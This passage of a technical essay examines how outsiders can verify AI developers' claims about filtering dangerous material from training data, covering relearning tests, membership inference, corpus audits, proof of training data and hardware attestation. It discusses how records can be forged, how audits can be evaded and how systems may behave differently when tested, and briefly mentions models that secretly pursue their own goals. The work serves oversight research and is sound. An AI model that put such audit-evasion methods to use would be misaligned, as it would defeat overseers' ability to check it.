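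The token count also depends on choices the tester makes. Glarou and Jaggi took their target from an unfiltered twin, which someone testing a released model seldom has. Without one, the tester must take a target from another model, and a different target gives a different count. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the training settings that brought each model to the target fastest. A tester who searched less thoroughly would find slower relearning, which would make the developer's safeguard look stronger than it is. The measure of success matters too. On medical prose, the largest suppressed model needed nine times as many tokens as the token-filtered one, but on medical questions the two were level by the end of a longer attack.

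These results come from small models, with one pretraining run per recipe. Even the 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, so anyone with a modest supply of text could have closed the gap. The relearning test does support a capability claim about how much data and computing people who hold the weights would need to teach the model the subject. For an open-weight release, this may be the most important claim, and outsiders can check it without pretraining anything.

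### Evo 2's missing viruses

Outsiders have run such tests on Evo 2, a model that learned from DNA sequences instead of text. Its developer, Arc Institute, claimed in its announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, that it had excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the model's data and had ensured that the model would not return productive answers to queries about them. The first is a claim about process and the second is a claim about capability, which others could test because Arc released the weights.

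Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that further training quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge, but in other cases much more training recovered little. They also found signs of relevant knowledge in the model's activations before any further training. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, which also tested the exclusion, found that further training partly restored the capability.

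None of this suggests that Arc failed to exclude the viruses. A model can learn much about a missing subject from related material, and anyone who doubts the exclusion can check the training dataset, which is public. Arc's statement about queries was also about the model as released, which Wei and colleagues had altered. Their results do undercut the idea that exclusion alone protects a model that anyone can train further.

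The tests also can't measure how much the exclusion achieved. Wei and colleagues compared Evo 2 with ESM 2, a model of protein sequences whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. The models differ in kind and in other data too, so outsiders can't attribute the gap between them to the exclusion alone. Measuring its effect would require a version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included. If the dataset were private, outsiders couldn't even check whether the viruses had been excluded. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on such models, warns that inaccessible datasets create uncertainty about capabilities, and that outsiders cannot easily resolve it.

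### Was this text in the training set?

If a developer claims to have removed certain texts from the training data, outsiders can test this more directly by taking one of those texts and trying to work out whether the model trained on it. Researchers call this membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) described a version that requires only the ability to query the model. They trained a second model to distinguish the target model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records, and tested the method on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. With language models, testers usually look at the loss, which tends to be lower on text the model has seen because the model gives that text higher probability. They set a threshold and guess that any text with a lower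 loss was in the training set.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no such guess can count as proof against a commercial model. Whoever accuses a developer must show that the test rarely accuses the innocent, which means putting a limit on its false-positive rate:

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained without x

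Here x is the text, T is the measurement (for example, the loss) and S is the set of results that the tester would treat as proof. To estimate the rate, the tester would have to train models on the developer's corpus without x and count how often the test flags x anyway. But outsiders don't know the corpus or the training procedure, and they couldn't afford the training runs even if they did. Effect claims have the same problem.

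The most common way around this is to estimate the false-positive rate on texts that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training data was collected. But later articles mention later events, which may lower the probability a model gives them regardless of whether it was trained on them. Another idea is to compare a published text with versions that the writer never published. Zhang and colleagues object with a hypothetical case in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. In this case, a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its corpus. The model would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the rest of the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about him, and the test would wrongly indicate that the model was trained on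 the books.

A model's familiarity with a virology paper's findings doesn't show that the paper slipped through a data filter, because the filter may have removed the paper but left news reports about it. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag data that merely resembles the training data. They described a hypothetical court case in which an outside auditor presents such a test and the company discredits it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar examples.

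Zhang and colleagues do accept some forms of proof that a model was trained on particular text. A publisher can hide a random string, called a canary, in each page before releasing it. Later, the publisher ranks the real string against all the strings it might have drawn, by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model was not trained on the string, the chance that the string ranks among the top k of n possibilities is at most k/n. A random nine-digit number has a billion possibilities, so requiring a place in the top ten million would limit the false-positive rate to 1%, and the publisher needs no second model. Zhang and colleagues also accept statistical watermarks in the text and long passages that a model reproduces word for word.

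If a journal hid unique strings, called canaries, in its virology papers, it could use them to detect that a developer's filter had missed some of those papers. The journal would have to add the strings before the developer collected the text, and the method would fail if the developer removed hidden strings during cleaning. Finding no trace of a string would not prove that the filter had caught the paper, since the model may have been trained on it without memorizing the string.

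### One document or a whole collection

Two methods from 2025 offer a different kind of guarantee, a limit on the share of errors in a list of flagged texts. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes a method that compares each text with others known to be outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues dispute this kind of calibration because the comparison texts may differ from the texts being tested in other ways. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also aims to control the rate of false identifications, and treats methods that need a reference model (a similar model trained without the text) as unsuitable for pretraining data.

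In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm measured how much a reference model helps. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of base training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and recipe. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The reference model came from the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order everywhere else.

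Training on a document once left a small but real trace. In 85% of pairs of ordinary documents new to the model, the inserted one gained more probability than its partner. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones, even with the exact twin for comparison. A negative result is therefore almost no evidence of removal. The test is negative for 96.2% of documents the model was trained on and 99% of those it wasn't, so a negative result lowers the odds that a document was in the corpus by less than 3%. The false-discovery control that the team tried, with the same measure and one threshold for all sources, flagged no inserted documents. Detection improved for short forum posts when they had their own threshold, and for papers that the team had inserted eight times, though the result for papers is rough because there were only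 about 100 pairs at each level of repetition.

Collections were much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group, at the usual 5% significance level. This makes the test suitable for checking filters, because a developer claims to have removed a whole category rather than one paper. But the test requires matched documents that were certainly not in the corpus. Training on other papers from the same scientific archive also made the papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out more probable, raising their average log-probability per token by 0.042, compared with 0.023 for training on the paper itself. A tester without matched documents would mostly have measured the model's familiarity with the field, the same error as in the Harry Potter case.

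Outsiders would gain something here from being able to train models. An independently seeded run, with the same data in a different order, was almost as good a reference as the twin. It needed 14 pairs instead of 13, while an earlier published checkpoint needed 87. However, the seeded run used the institute's exact data mixture, and Banaei and colleagues treat its result as the best an outsider could hope for. With a closed model, outsiders have neither the mixture nor the recipe, and computing power alone would not provide them.

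### The same weights from different data

The difficulties so far concern how much a tester can infer from weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that for some questions about training data the weights don't determine an answer at all. Training software processes examples in batches and adjusts the weights by the average of the changes that the examples in a batch call for:

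new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + … + g_b)/b

Here g_i is the gradient for example i, b is the number of examples in the batch, and η sets the size of the step. Different batches can have the same average gradient, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. A developer who trained on a batch containing a forbidden text could therefore find another batch without it that produces almost the same step, and claim to have used that one to reach the same final weights.

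Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend asks for a brick back, and another has lent an identical one that is still in the box, the builder can return that one without touching the castle. Looking at the castle won't reveal whose brick is in it. Even a log of every checkpoint and batch doesn't formally prove that a text was absent from the training data, since the developer can swap batches in the log. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can make auditable is that it used a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny.

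This argument is strong for single documents but weaker for whole subjects. The proof that such substitutes exist assumes that the original and replacement batches come from the same data distribution, whereas a corpus without virology has a different one. Gardening pages are unlikely to push the weights in the same direction as a batch of virology papers. If a model answers expert virology questions in detail, that is good evidence against a claim to have removed the subject, though not formal proof. The argument does apply to the few documents that a filter may have missed, and the weights can't settle whether the model was trained on those.

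Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replied that forgeries are easier to catch than earlier work had suggested. Recomputing a training step on different hardware never gives exactly the same weights, and a forger hopes that a verifier will mistake the error from a swapped batch for this ordinary noise. They found that the errors from existing forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger than the noise. Better forgeries may exist, but they conjecture that finding one made of valid training examples may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *zkUnlearner* (2025) instead uses cryptographic proofs of unlearning designed to resist two known ways of forging batches. Both approaches require the developer's training records, or proofs the developer has computed from them, so someone who has only the finished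 weights can use neither.

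## What can auditors learn from the data and the filter?

An auditor who can see the corpus, the filter and the records of the training run can check whether a developer removed a subject by reading and counting documents, instead of inferring it from the weights. But a corpus may hold hundreds of millions of documents, and experts can read only a tiny fraction of them.

### Reading the rule and running it again

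An audit would begin with the developer's definition of harmful text, since every later figure depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues defined harmful text by example, using papers that experts had chosen. Chen and colleagues wrote instructions describing what counts as harmful, then tried a second version that focused on a different aspect of the subject. The auditor looks for what a definition leaves out. If it covers only pathogens, the filter could work perfectly and still leave instructions for making nerve agents in the corpus.

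The auditor then reads the code, because a written description may be ambiguous. In one passage of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues describe a keyword search that flags documents with two or more blocked terms. In another, they describe it as passing every document with two or fewer. The first rule flags a document with exactly two terms and the second passes it, so the auditor can tell which rule the team ran only by reading the code.

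The logs matter too, because a single setting can change what a filter removes. The team's classifier gave each document a score between 0 and 1, and its usual threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of the documents in the second phase of pretraining. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced that to 2.02%. An auditor would want the threshold from the log of the run that produced the training corpus, in case the developer changed the settings afterwards.

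With the code and the threshold, the auditor can rerun the filter on a random sample of the original corpus and check that it keeps and removes the same documents as the developer's run. The full filtering run took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 processors, so a sample of 300,000 of the 410 million documents would take roughly two processor-hours at the same rate. A mismatch would suggest that the developer had used a different version of the filter or corpus. If the results match, that confirms the filter ran as described, but the auditor still has to find out whether it caught the harmful text.

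### Documents on both sides of the threshold

Experts have to read and label documents to estimate the filter's precision and recall. Labels on the removed documents are enough to estimate precision. Recall also requires labels on the documents the filter kept, because any harmful ones among them are its misses.

Developers can easily skip checking what their filter missed. Chen and colleagues reviewed samples that their classifier had flagged and found that the samples matched the material they wanted to remove. That is evidence of good precision, but it doesn't show what the classifier missed.

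O'Brien and colleagues estimated recall at 98%, but most of the target documents behind that figure were scientific papers, or papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams. The only web pages the team added to the test were ones that the keyword search had already flagged, so the search could not miss them. The reported figures are consistent with this. Without the web pages, the test set held 9,782 target documents, and the search caught 98.02% of them, or 9,588. Adding 1,027 target web pages, all caught, gives 10,615 out of 10,809, which is the 98.21% that the team reported for the larger set.

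The 98% figure therefore measures how well the search recognises scientific papers and their rewritten versions. It is weak evidence of how well the search recognises a forum post or a student's blog that covers the same material in other words. An auditor could check this by reading a random sample of the web pages that the search let through.

### When the sample comes back clean

Suppose that auditors draw n documents at random from those the filter kept and find no harmful ones. If the true share of harmful documents is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest share that the sample leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

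(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 300,000 documents puts the upper bound at 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. The public corpus that O'Brien and colleagues started from had about 410 million documents before filtering. A filtered corpus of that size could still contain up to 4,100 harmful documents. Their strict filter left about 375 million documents, which lowers the figure to about 3,750. A single harmful document in the sample would raise the bound for 410 million documents to about 6,500.

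A filter's recall can look excellent even when it misses thousands of documents. At a threshold of 0.5, the team's classifier marked about 3.9 million first-phase documents (0.94%) as target material. If that is roughly the true number of target documents and the filter missed 3,750 of them, its recall is 99.9%.

Reading 300,000 documents at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of one expert's working time. Halving the bound would double the work. Auditors can do better by reading where missed documents are most likely to be, which is usually just below the threshold. Suppose that they read 30,000 documents, all drawn at random from the 1% of kept documents with the highest scores, and find nothing harmful. That band holds 4.1 million documents, so the rule of three allows at most 410 harmful ones in it. If the band contains a share q of all the harmful documents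 the filter missed, the bound for the whole corpus is

410 / q

With q at 0.9, this comes to about 460 documents, a bound nine times tighter than before from a tenth of the reading. If q is only 0.1, the bound is back at 4,100, and a lower q makes it worse than the one from random sampling. The bound therefore depends on whether the harmful documents the classifier misses still get fairly high scores. Auditors could estimate q by taking harmful texts that the developer has never seen, rewriting them in the style of ordinary web pages, and scoring them. Among the texts that pass the filter, the share in the top band is an estimate of q. It would still be sensible to read some low-scoring documents, in case the classifier gives low scores to a kind of harmful text nobody thought to test.

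### Searching a corpus on someone else's computer

Auditors can also look for documents the filter missed, using a search that doesn't depend on the developer's classifier. EleutherAI tried this with OpenMined, which develops PySyft, software for analysing data that stays on its owner's machines. EleutherAI played the developer, holding a private training set of more than 200,000 documents. The set contained web text, instruction-following examples and a UK AI Security Institute collection with a lot of material on three relatively benign microbes, which stood in for dangerous ones.

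The evaluator searched with TF-IDF, a method that ranks documents by how often a term appears in them and gives more weight to terms that are rare in the rest of the collection. The partners also considered grouping documents by topic and searching by meaning, but did not test either. Their results therefore compare three search terms under one method:

| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall |
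|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search did best on "subtilis", probably because people write that name in fewer ways. EleutherAI considered recall especially important because large models can learn from even a few loosely related documents. Recall also matters because a false hit takes an auditor a minute to read, whereas a missed document stays in the corpus.

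A search with known recall can give a much tighter bound than random sampling. Suppose each harmful document has a 57% chance of turning up, as with "influenza", and the search finds none. The chance that four documents all escaped is 0.43⁴, or about 3%, so at 95% confidence no more than three remain. But this assumes that the search misses documents independently, and EleutherAI found that many of the documents it missed were about products and reagents. A corpus could contain thousands of such pages, and the search might return almost none.

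EleutherAI could calculate recall only because it knew which documents in the set were dangerous. Nobody has such a list for a developer's real corpus. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure how well their method works before running it on private data.

### Inspection without a copy of the data

The evaluator never had direct access to the private documents. It received mock data with the same structure, wrote and tested its search on that, and sent the code to EleutherAI. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents and checked the results before releasing a summary.

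Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes similar arrangements for post-training data, to catch models that secretly pursue their own goals. It distinguishes diffuse information, such as training data, which is valuable mainly in bulk, from concentrated information, such as a training method that fits in a few sentences. Developers can protect diffuse information by having auditors work on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave those machines. Concentrated information is harder to protect because auditors can't unlearn it, so the standard remedy is a confidentiality agreement. By this distinction, a pretraining corpus is mostly diffuse, while the filter's keyword list or an unusual source of data would be concentrated.

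An auditor can start without seeing the documents. Apollo Research suggests that the evaluator write grading prompts for a language model, and that the developer run the model over the data and return only the scores. For a filter audit, the prompts would contain the auditor's own definition of harmful text, and the model would grade the documents that the filter had kept. Apollo expects that evaluators would almost certainly need some raw data to improve their prompts, and suggests that the developer return only the highest-scoring examples or those on which different graders disagree most. These examples are also the most likely to show what a filter missed.

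The pages a filter removes may also be the most dangerous in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered dataset as a precaution, although the removed material was only a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Anyone with both the filtered and unfiltered versions could compare them and extract the suspect documents. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason, apart from commercial secrecy, to watch what an auditor takes away.

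### What auditors need to keep from developers

Auditors also have reason to keep their search terms secret. In EleutherAI's test, the data holder reviewed the evaluator's code and would have seen the search terms in it. A dishonest developer who saw the terms could delete matching pages from the copy the auditor searches, even though the model had already trained on those pages. Auditors could prevent this by having the developer commit to the contents of the corpus, for example with a cryptographic fingerprint, before the auditors reveal their search terms.

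Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators may need to withhold their test sets, their methods and even their metrics. They compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official test procedure and behaved differently outside it. They also point out that a developer who knew a classifier would be judged on recall, the share of true cases it catches, could raise recall at the expense of other measures; a filter that deletes everything, for example, has perfect recall.

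According to Bucknall and colleagues, most proposals for private auditing protect only the developer. One proposal lets auditors run many kinds of analysis on a private dataset, but the owner has to read and approve the code first. If auditors could only ask whether a given text is in the dataset, they might find a copyright violation, but they probably could not find harmful material that nobody has listed in advance.

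Bucknall and colleagues suggest using a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' information, cryptographic guarantees, or secure chips that hide the developer's data from the evaluator and the evaluator's test from the developer. None of these is ready. Developers might not accept an intermediary. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would prove a developer was not logging an evaluator's queries. The one trial of secure chips they describe could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

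One argument against this secrecy is that developers know their own systems best and can help auditors who explain what they are doing. After an outside group tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the group find more if it had known more about the group's method. Bucknall and colleagues answer that auditors could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and better information while staying independent. This seems right for filters, because a developer can fully explain its definition, code and data sources without knowing which documents the auditor will read or which terms they will search for.

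The US National Nuclear Security Administration could not share classified material with Anthropic, so it provided a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so it built a classifier from the list and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and the agency checked that the scores matched the expected labels. The classifier detected 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms on the harmless prompts. When Anthropic used it on real conversations, however, it flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. Although this classifier was for chatbot conversations, an audit of a pretraining filter could divide the work in the same way, provided that the auditors also tested the filter on real documents.

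### What the remaining text teaches a model

An auditor can settle a process claim such as "we removed this material with this classifier" with the definition, the code, a matching rerun and labels on both sides of the threshold. The developer would also have to prove that the model was trained on the corpus the auditor inspected. EleutherAI left this problem to future work.

An effect claim is harder to verify, because a count of harmful documents does not convert into an amount of knowledge. At the average length in the corpus of O'Brien and colleagues, 4,100 documents contain about 5 million tokens, or only a hundred-thousandth of the total. Yet in the relearning test by Glarou and Jaggi, the largest document-filtered model matched its unfiltered counterpart after training on a fiftieth of that amount in one concentrated dose. A model would probably learn much less from the same text scattered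 through a large corpus, but an auditor who knows only the number of remaining documents can't tell how much less.

Even an audit confirming that a filter removed every harmful document would not show that the model resists tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) includes a proof covering this case. If the safe and harmful documents were drawn independently, complete filtering leaves zero mutual information between the harmful documents and the pretrained weights, meaning that the weights reveal nothing about those particular documents. But the safe documents may still teach the model parts of the harmful task, and zero mutual information does not determine how the model would learn in later training. Someone who obtained the weights might be able to teach it the rest quickly.

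Models can also learn from text that an auditor would label harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that researchers trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and could then elicit basic French from it. An expert sorting those documents by language would have labelled them English. The paper's own filters target text that contains medical knowledge, which it describes as a proxy for the text that makes a model better at medicine. The two kinds of text overlap heavily but are not the same.

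The experiments in that paper also show how poorly a classifier's score can predict the effect of the filter built on it. One filter removed whole documents using a classifier with an F1 score of 0.94, and the other removed single tokens using a classifier with a score of 0.89. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with the document filter predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With the token filter, the fraction was less than a seven-thousandth. An auditor comparing the scores might have preferred the document filter, even though its effect was weaker. Part of the auditor's difficulty is that the scores are not directly comparable, since one classifier judges documents and the other judges tokens.

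Classifier scores are still informative when other things are equal, since the token classifiers with higher scores made more effective filters. But poor classifiers could also work well if the researchers lowered the threshold, accepted the loss of more harmless text, and trained with enough computation. An auditor who rejected a filter for its low precision could therefore be rejecting one that works. An auditor could also wrongly accept a filter because its classifier scored well. One of Anthropic's filters included the classifier that scored best in testing, yet it failed to reduce what the model knew.

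Large differences in what a filter removes may hardly affect the model. O'Brien and colleagues filtered each of the two phases of pretraining with either a keyword search alone or a keyword search whose matches a classifier then checked, and they tried all four combinations. An audit would have found clear differences between these filters in precision and in the number of documents deleted. Yet the four filtered models averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% on their two stricter tests of dangerous knowledge, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered model.

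To turn a bound on remaining documents into a bound on ability, auditors would need a curve showing how much a model's score rises as more harmful text stays in the corpus. Someone would have to train models to produce that curve, though not necessarily the auditor. O'Brien and colleagues released one model that could supply a useful point on it. They trained this model with the filter's threshold at 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the first-phase documents instead of 8.42%. They did not include it in their main experiments, but anyone can download it and run the same tests.

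## Can a training run be verified without repeating it?

An auditor who finds a corpus clean still has to know that the developer trained the model on it. A dishonest developer could show the auditor a filtered corpus and train on the unfiltered one, or train on both. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public data trust, describes a company that trains first on text it scraped privately and then on the approved data.

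*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a training run without repeating all of it, called proof of training data. The developer keeps a detailed record of the run, and the auditor tests whether the record could be genuine while repeating only small parts of the training. The paper points out that a government that routinely repeated whole runs and compared the results would need as much computing power as every AI developer combined.

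### What the developer records

The record has three parts: the training data D, the settings M needed to reproduce the run, and a series of checkpoints W₀, W₁, …, W_m. W₀ is the random starting weights and W_m is the finished model, so the checkpoints divide the run into m segments. Developers already save checkpoints, so the main new requirement is to fix the random seed, the number the software uses to generate the starting weights and the order of the documents.

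If developers could choose the seed freely, they could work backwards from a finished model. They could pick "random" starting weights that lie close to the final ones, or assemble batches of harmless text that push the weights in the desired direction, the kind of forgery that Thudi and colleagues described. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the seed s from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

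Here d₁ to d_a are the documents, H is a cryptographic hash (a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint), and ∘ joins the fingerprints end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can train on the same data more than once. Changing one character of one document changes s, which changes the starting weights and the order of the whole corpus. A forger who swapped a document after the run would have checkpoints that no longer matched the order in the record. The same shuffle sets aside some validation documents that the developer must not train on.

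This makes forgery hard but not provably impossible. Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that nobody could find a seed that leads to weights chosen in advance.

### Replaying a few segments

To check segment i, the auditor loads checkpoint W_{i−1}, trains it on the documents listed for that segment, and compares the result, Ŵ_i, with the developer's checkpoint W_i:

error = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)

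The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that training moved the weights. An honestly reported segment should give a small error, though rarely zero, because different chips round numbers differently.

Replaying every segment would repeat the run, so the auditor picks some at random. The developer must commit to the record first, for example by publishing a fingerprint of all the checkpoints, or it could repair the chosen segments. Suppose that the run has K segments, that the developer falsified R of them, and that the auditor replays q. The chance of picking at least one falsified segment is

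P = 1 − C(K − R, q) / C(K, q)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, a later replay method, use the same formula to work out how often an honest developer would fail an audit by bad luck. For a run of 1,000 segments it gives:

| Segments replayed | 1 falsified | 10 falsified | 100 falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
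| 50 | 5% | 40% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 258 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Random replay is good at catching widespread cheating but often misses a single falsified segment. A 95% chance of catching at least one of ten falsified segments requires replaying about a quarter of the original run. The figures assume that replaying a falsified segment always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, 100 replays would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the ten, instead of 65%.

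### A cheap test for every segment

Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that the auditor can afford to run on every segment. A language model briefly overfits to text it has just seen, predicting it a little better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure the advantage for a document d at checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation documents) − (loss on d)

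and then take the change over the segment:

ΔM = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

In an honest record, ΔM is unusually high for the documents of segment i. If the checkpoint were unrelated to those documents, each would have an even chance of scoring above the median for the whole corpus. An auditor who sampled 100 documents and found 70 above the median could dismiss luck, which would produce 70 or more only about once in 25,000 tries.

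The auditor can also use these scores to estimate the largest share of a segment that the developer could have skipped. The auditor first finds the score below which a tenth of the validation documents fall. About a tenth of any skipped documents should also fall below that score, along with a few of the documents the model did train on. If 4% of the segment's documents fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment. A high limit doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, but the auditor can use it to choose which segments to replay.

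Not counting replays, these checks take about 1.3% of the computing used for the original run. The auditor measures the loss on 1% samples four times: twice on the segment's documents, at the checkpoints before and after it, once on validation documents, and once on documents from the rest of the corpus. Measuring loss takes about a third as much computing as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%.

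### Which false records get through

Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained from scratch on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, in 18 segments. They also looked for the overfitting effect in three of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, because EleutherAI had published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in the larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training.

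The tests detected several kinds of false record. When the team joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of memorizing the earlier documents. Blending the two sets of weights hid the jump, but the blended checkpoints lacked the usual overfitting to their own segments. The test for skipped data also distinguished complete segments from those where the team had left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data.

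For a claim about filtering, the more serious fraud is training on extra documents that the record leaves out. The overfitting test missed this even when the team added 50% more data to a segment, because auditors can't test documents they don't know about. The addition was detectable from how far the weights moved, as was a 5% addition of text from the code-hosting site GitHub, and replaying the segment confirmed the extra data. Choi and colleagues say that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection.

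A small amount of added data may be enough to defeat a filter. Each GPT-2 segment held about 490 million tokens, so 5% was about 25 million. The largest document-filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's relearning tests needed about 1/250 as many to catch up. The models and setting were different, but the comparison suggests that a developer could restore much of what a filter removed by adding far less data than in any case Choi and colleagues caught. It could also do this after pretraining, and their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance.

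"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" reported in 2023 that its method, proof of training data, defeated every published attack on proof of learning, the earlier method on which it built. Su and colleagues have since tested an attacker who knows the verification rules and nudges each training step towards a chosen behaviour. This attacker got past proof of training data in at least one setting, so the 2023 result no longer settles whether the method is secure.

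### Making two computers agree

Replaying a run may also fail to reproduce the same model, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the sum. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders, and over a long run these differences can produce noticeably different models. The auditor then can't tell whether a small discrepancy comes from fraud or rounding.

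One remedy, described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), is for the developer to compute at higher precision than the model needs, round the results, and record which way it rounded values near the boundary. An auditor who copies those choices gets exactly the same weights. This worked across three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning a GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor's replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training.

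*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead forces every GPU to add in the same order. Training a Llama model of 1 billion parameters this way took 67% longer on one type of GPU, and a light form of fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. Because repeating the same training then gives exactly the same results, two parties whose results differ can find the first step, and then the single operation, where they diverge. A referee with little computing power can recompute just that operation. But each party used only one GPU, and the paper left training across many GPUs, which large models need, to future work.

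Su and colleagues allow for the differences. They run honest training on ten types of GPU, record how far the gradients differ, and reject a segment only if its difference exceeds three times that range. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, and checking added 14.3% overhead to training. They designed the method for post-training, where the starting model and dataset are public, and the largest test they describe trained about 1 billion of a model's 4 billion parameters.

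### Chips that sign what they ran

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check a signature instead of repeating the training run. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter through ordinary software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded, which an outsider can verify against the manufacturer's records.

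Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use this to tie a model to its data. The signed statement includes fingerprints of the training data, the settings and the finished weights. Training corpora are too large for protected memory and the software reads them in random order, so the system fingerprints each record b, together with its position, as the software reads it, and multiplies the results:

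fingerprint of the data = h(b₁) × h(b₂) × … × h(b_n)

Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the auditor gets the same number whatever order the software read the data in. The signed statement can also cover preprocessing. A developer could obtain one signature showing that a certain filter turned corpus A into corpus B, and another showing that training on corpus B produced a certain model. Secretly adding even one document would change the corpus's fingerprint, so this method would detect small additions that proof of training data can miss. Further training would change the fingerprint of the weights.

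The team trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 this way on a single NVIDIA H100 and fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. The overhead was under 11% for common operations, although fingerprinting a dataset kept on disk increased preprocessing time by about 60%. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, newer systems extend the protection to several GPUs and encrypt the links between them. For older GPUs without such protection, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that a protected processor recompute random samples of the GPU's work, which combines attestation with replay.

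This method is vulnerable to physical attacks on the chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that Intel and NVIDIA can be trusted, and they exclude attacks on the hardware and leaks through side channels such as timing. But a large AI company being audited may own the building where the chips are. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

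*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers could in theory attest to the data they used, but that they typically made general claims in model cards that nobody could verify. Anthropic's 2026 sentence about "classification" is still a general claim of this kind.

### Proof by mathematics

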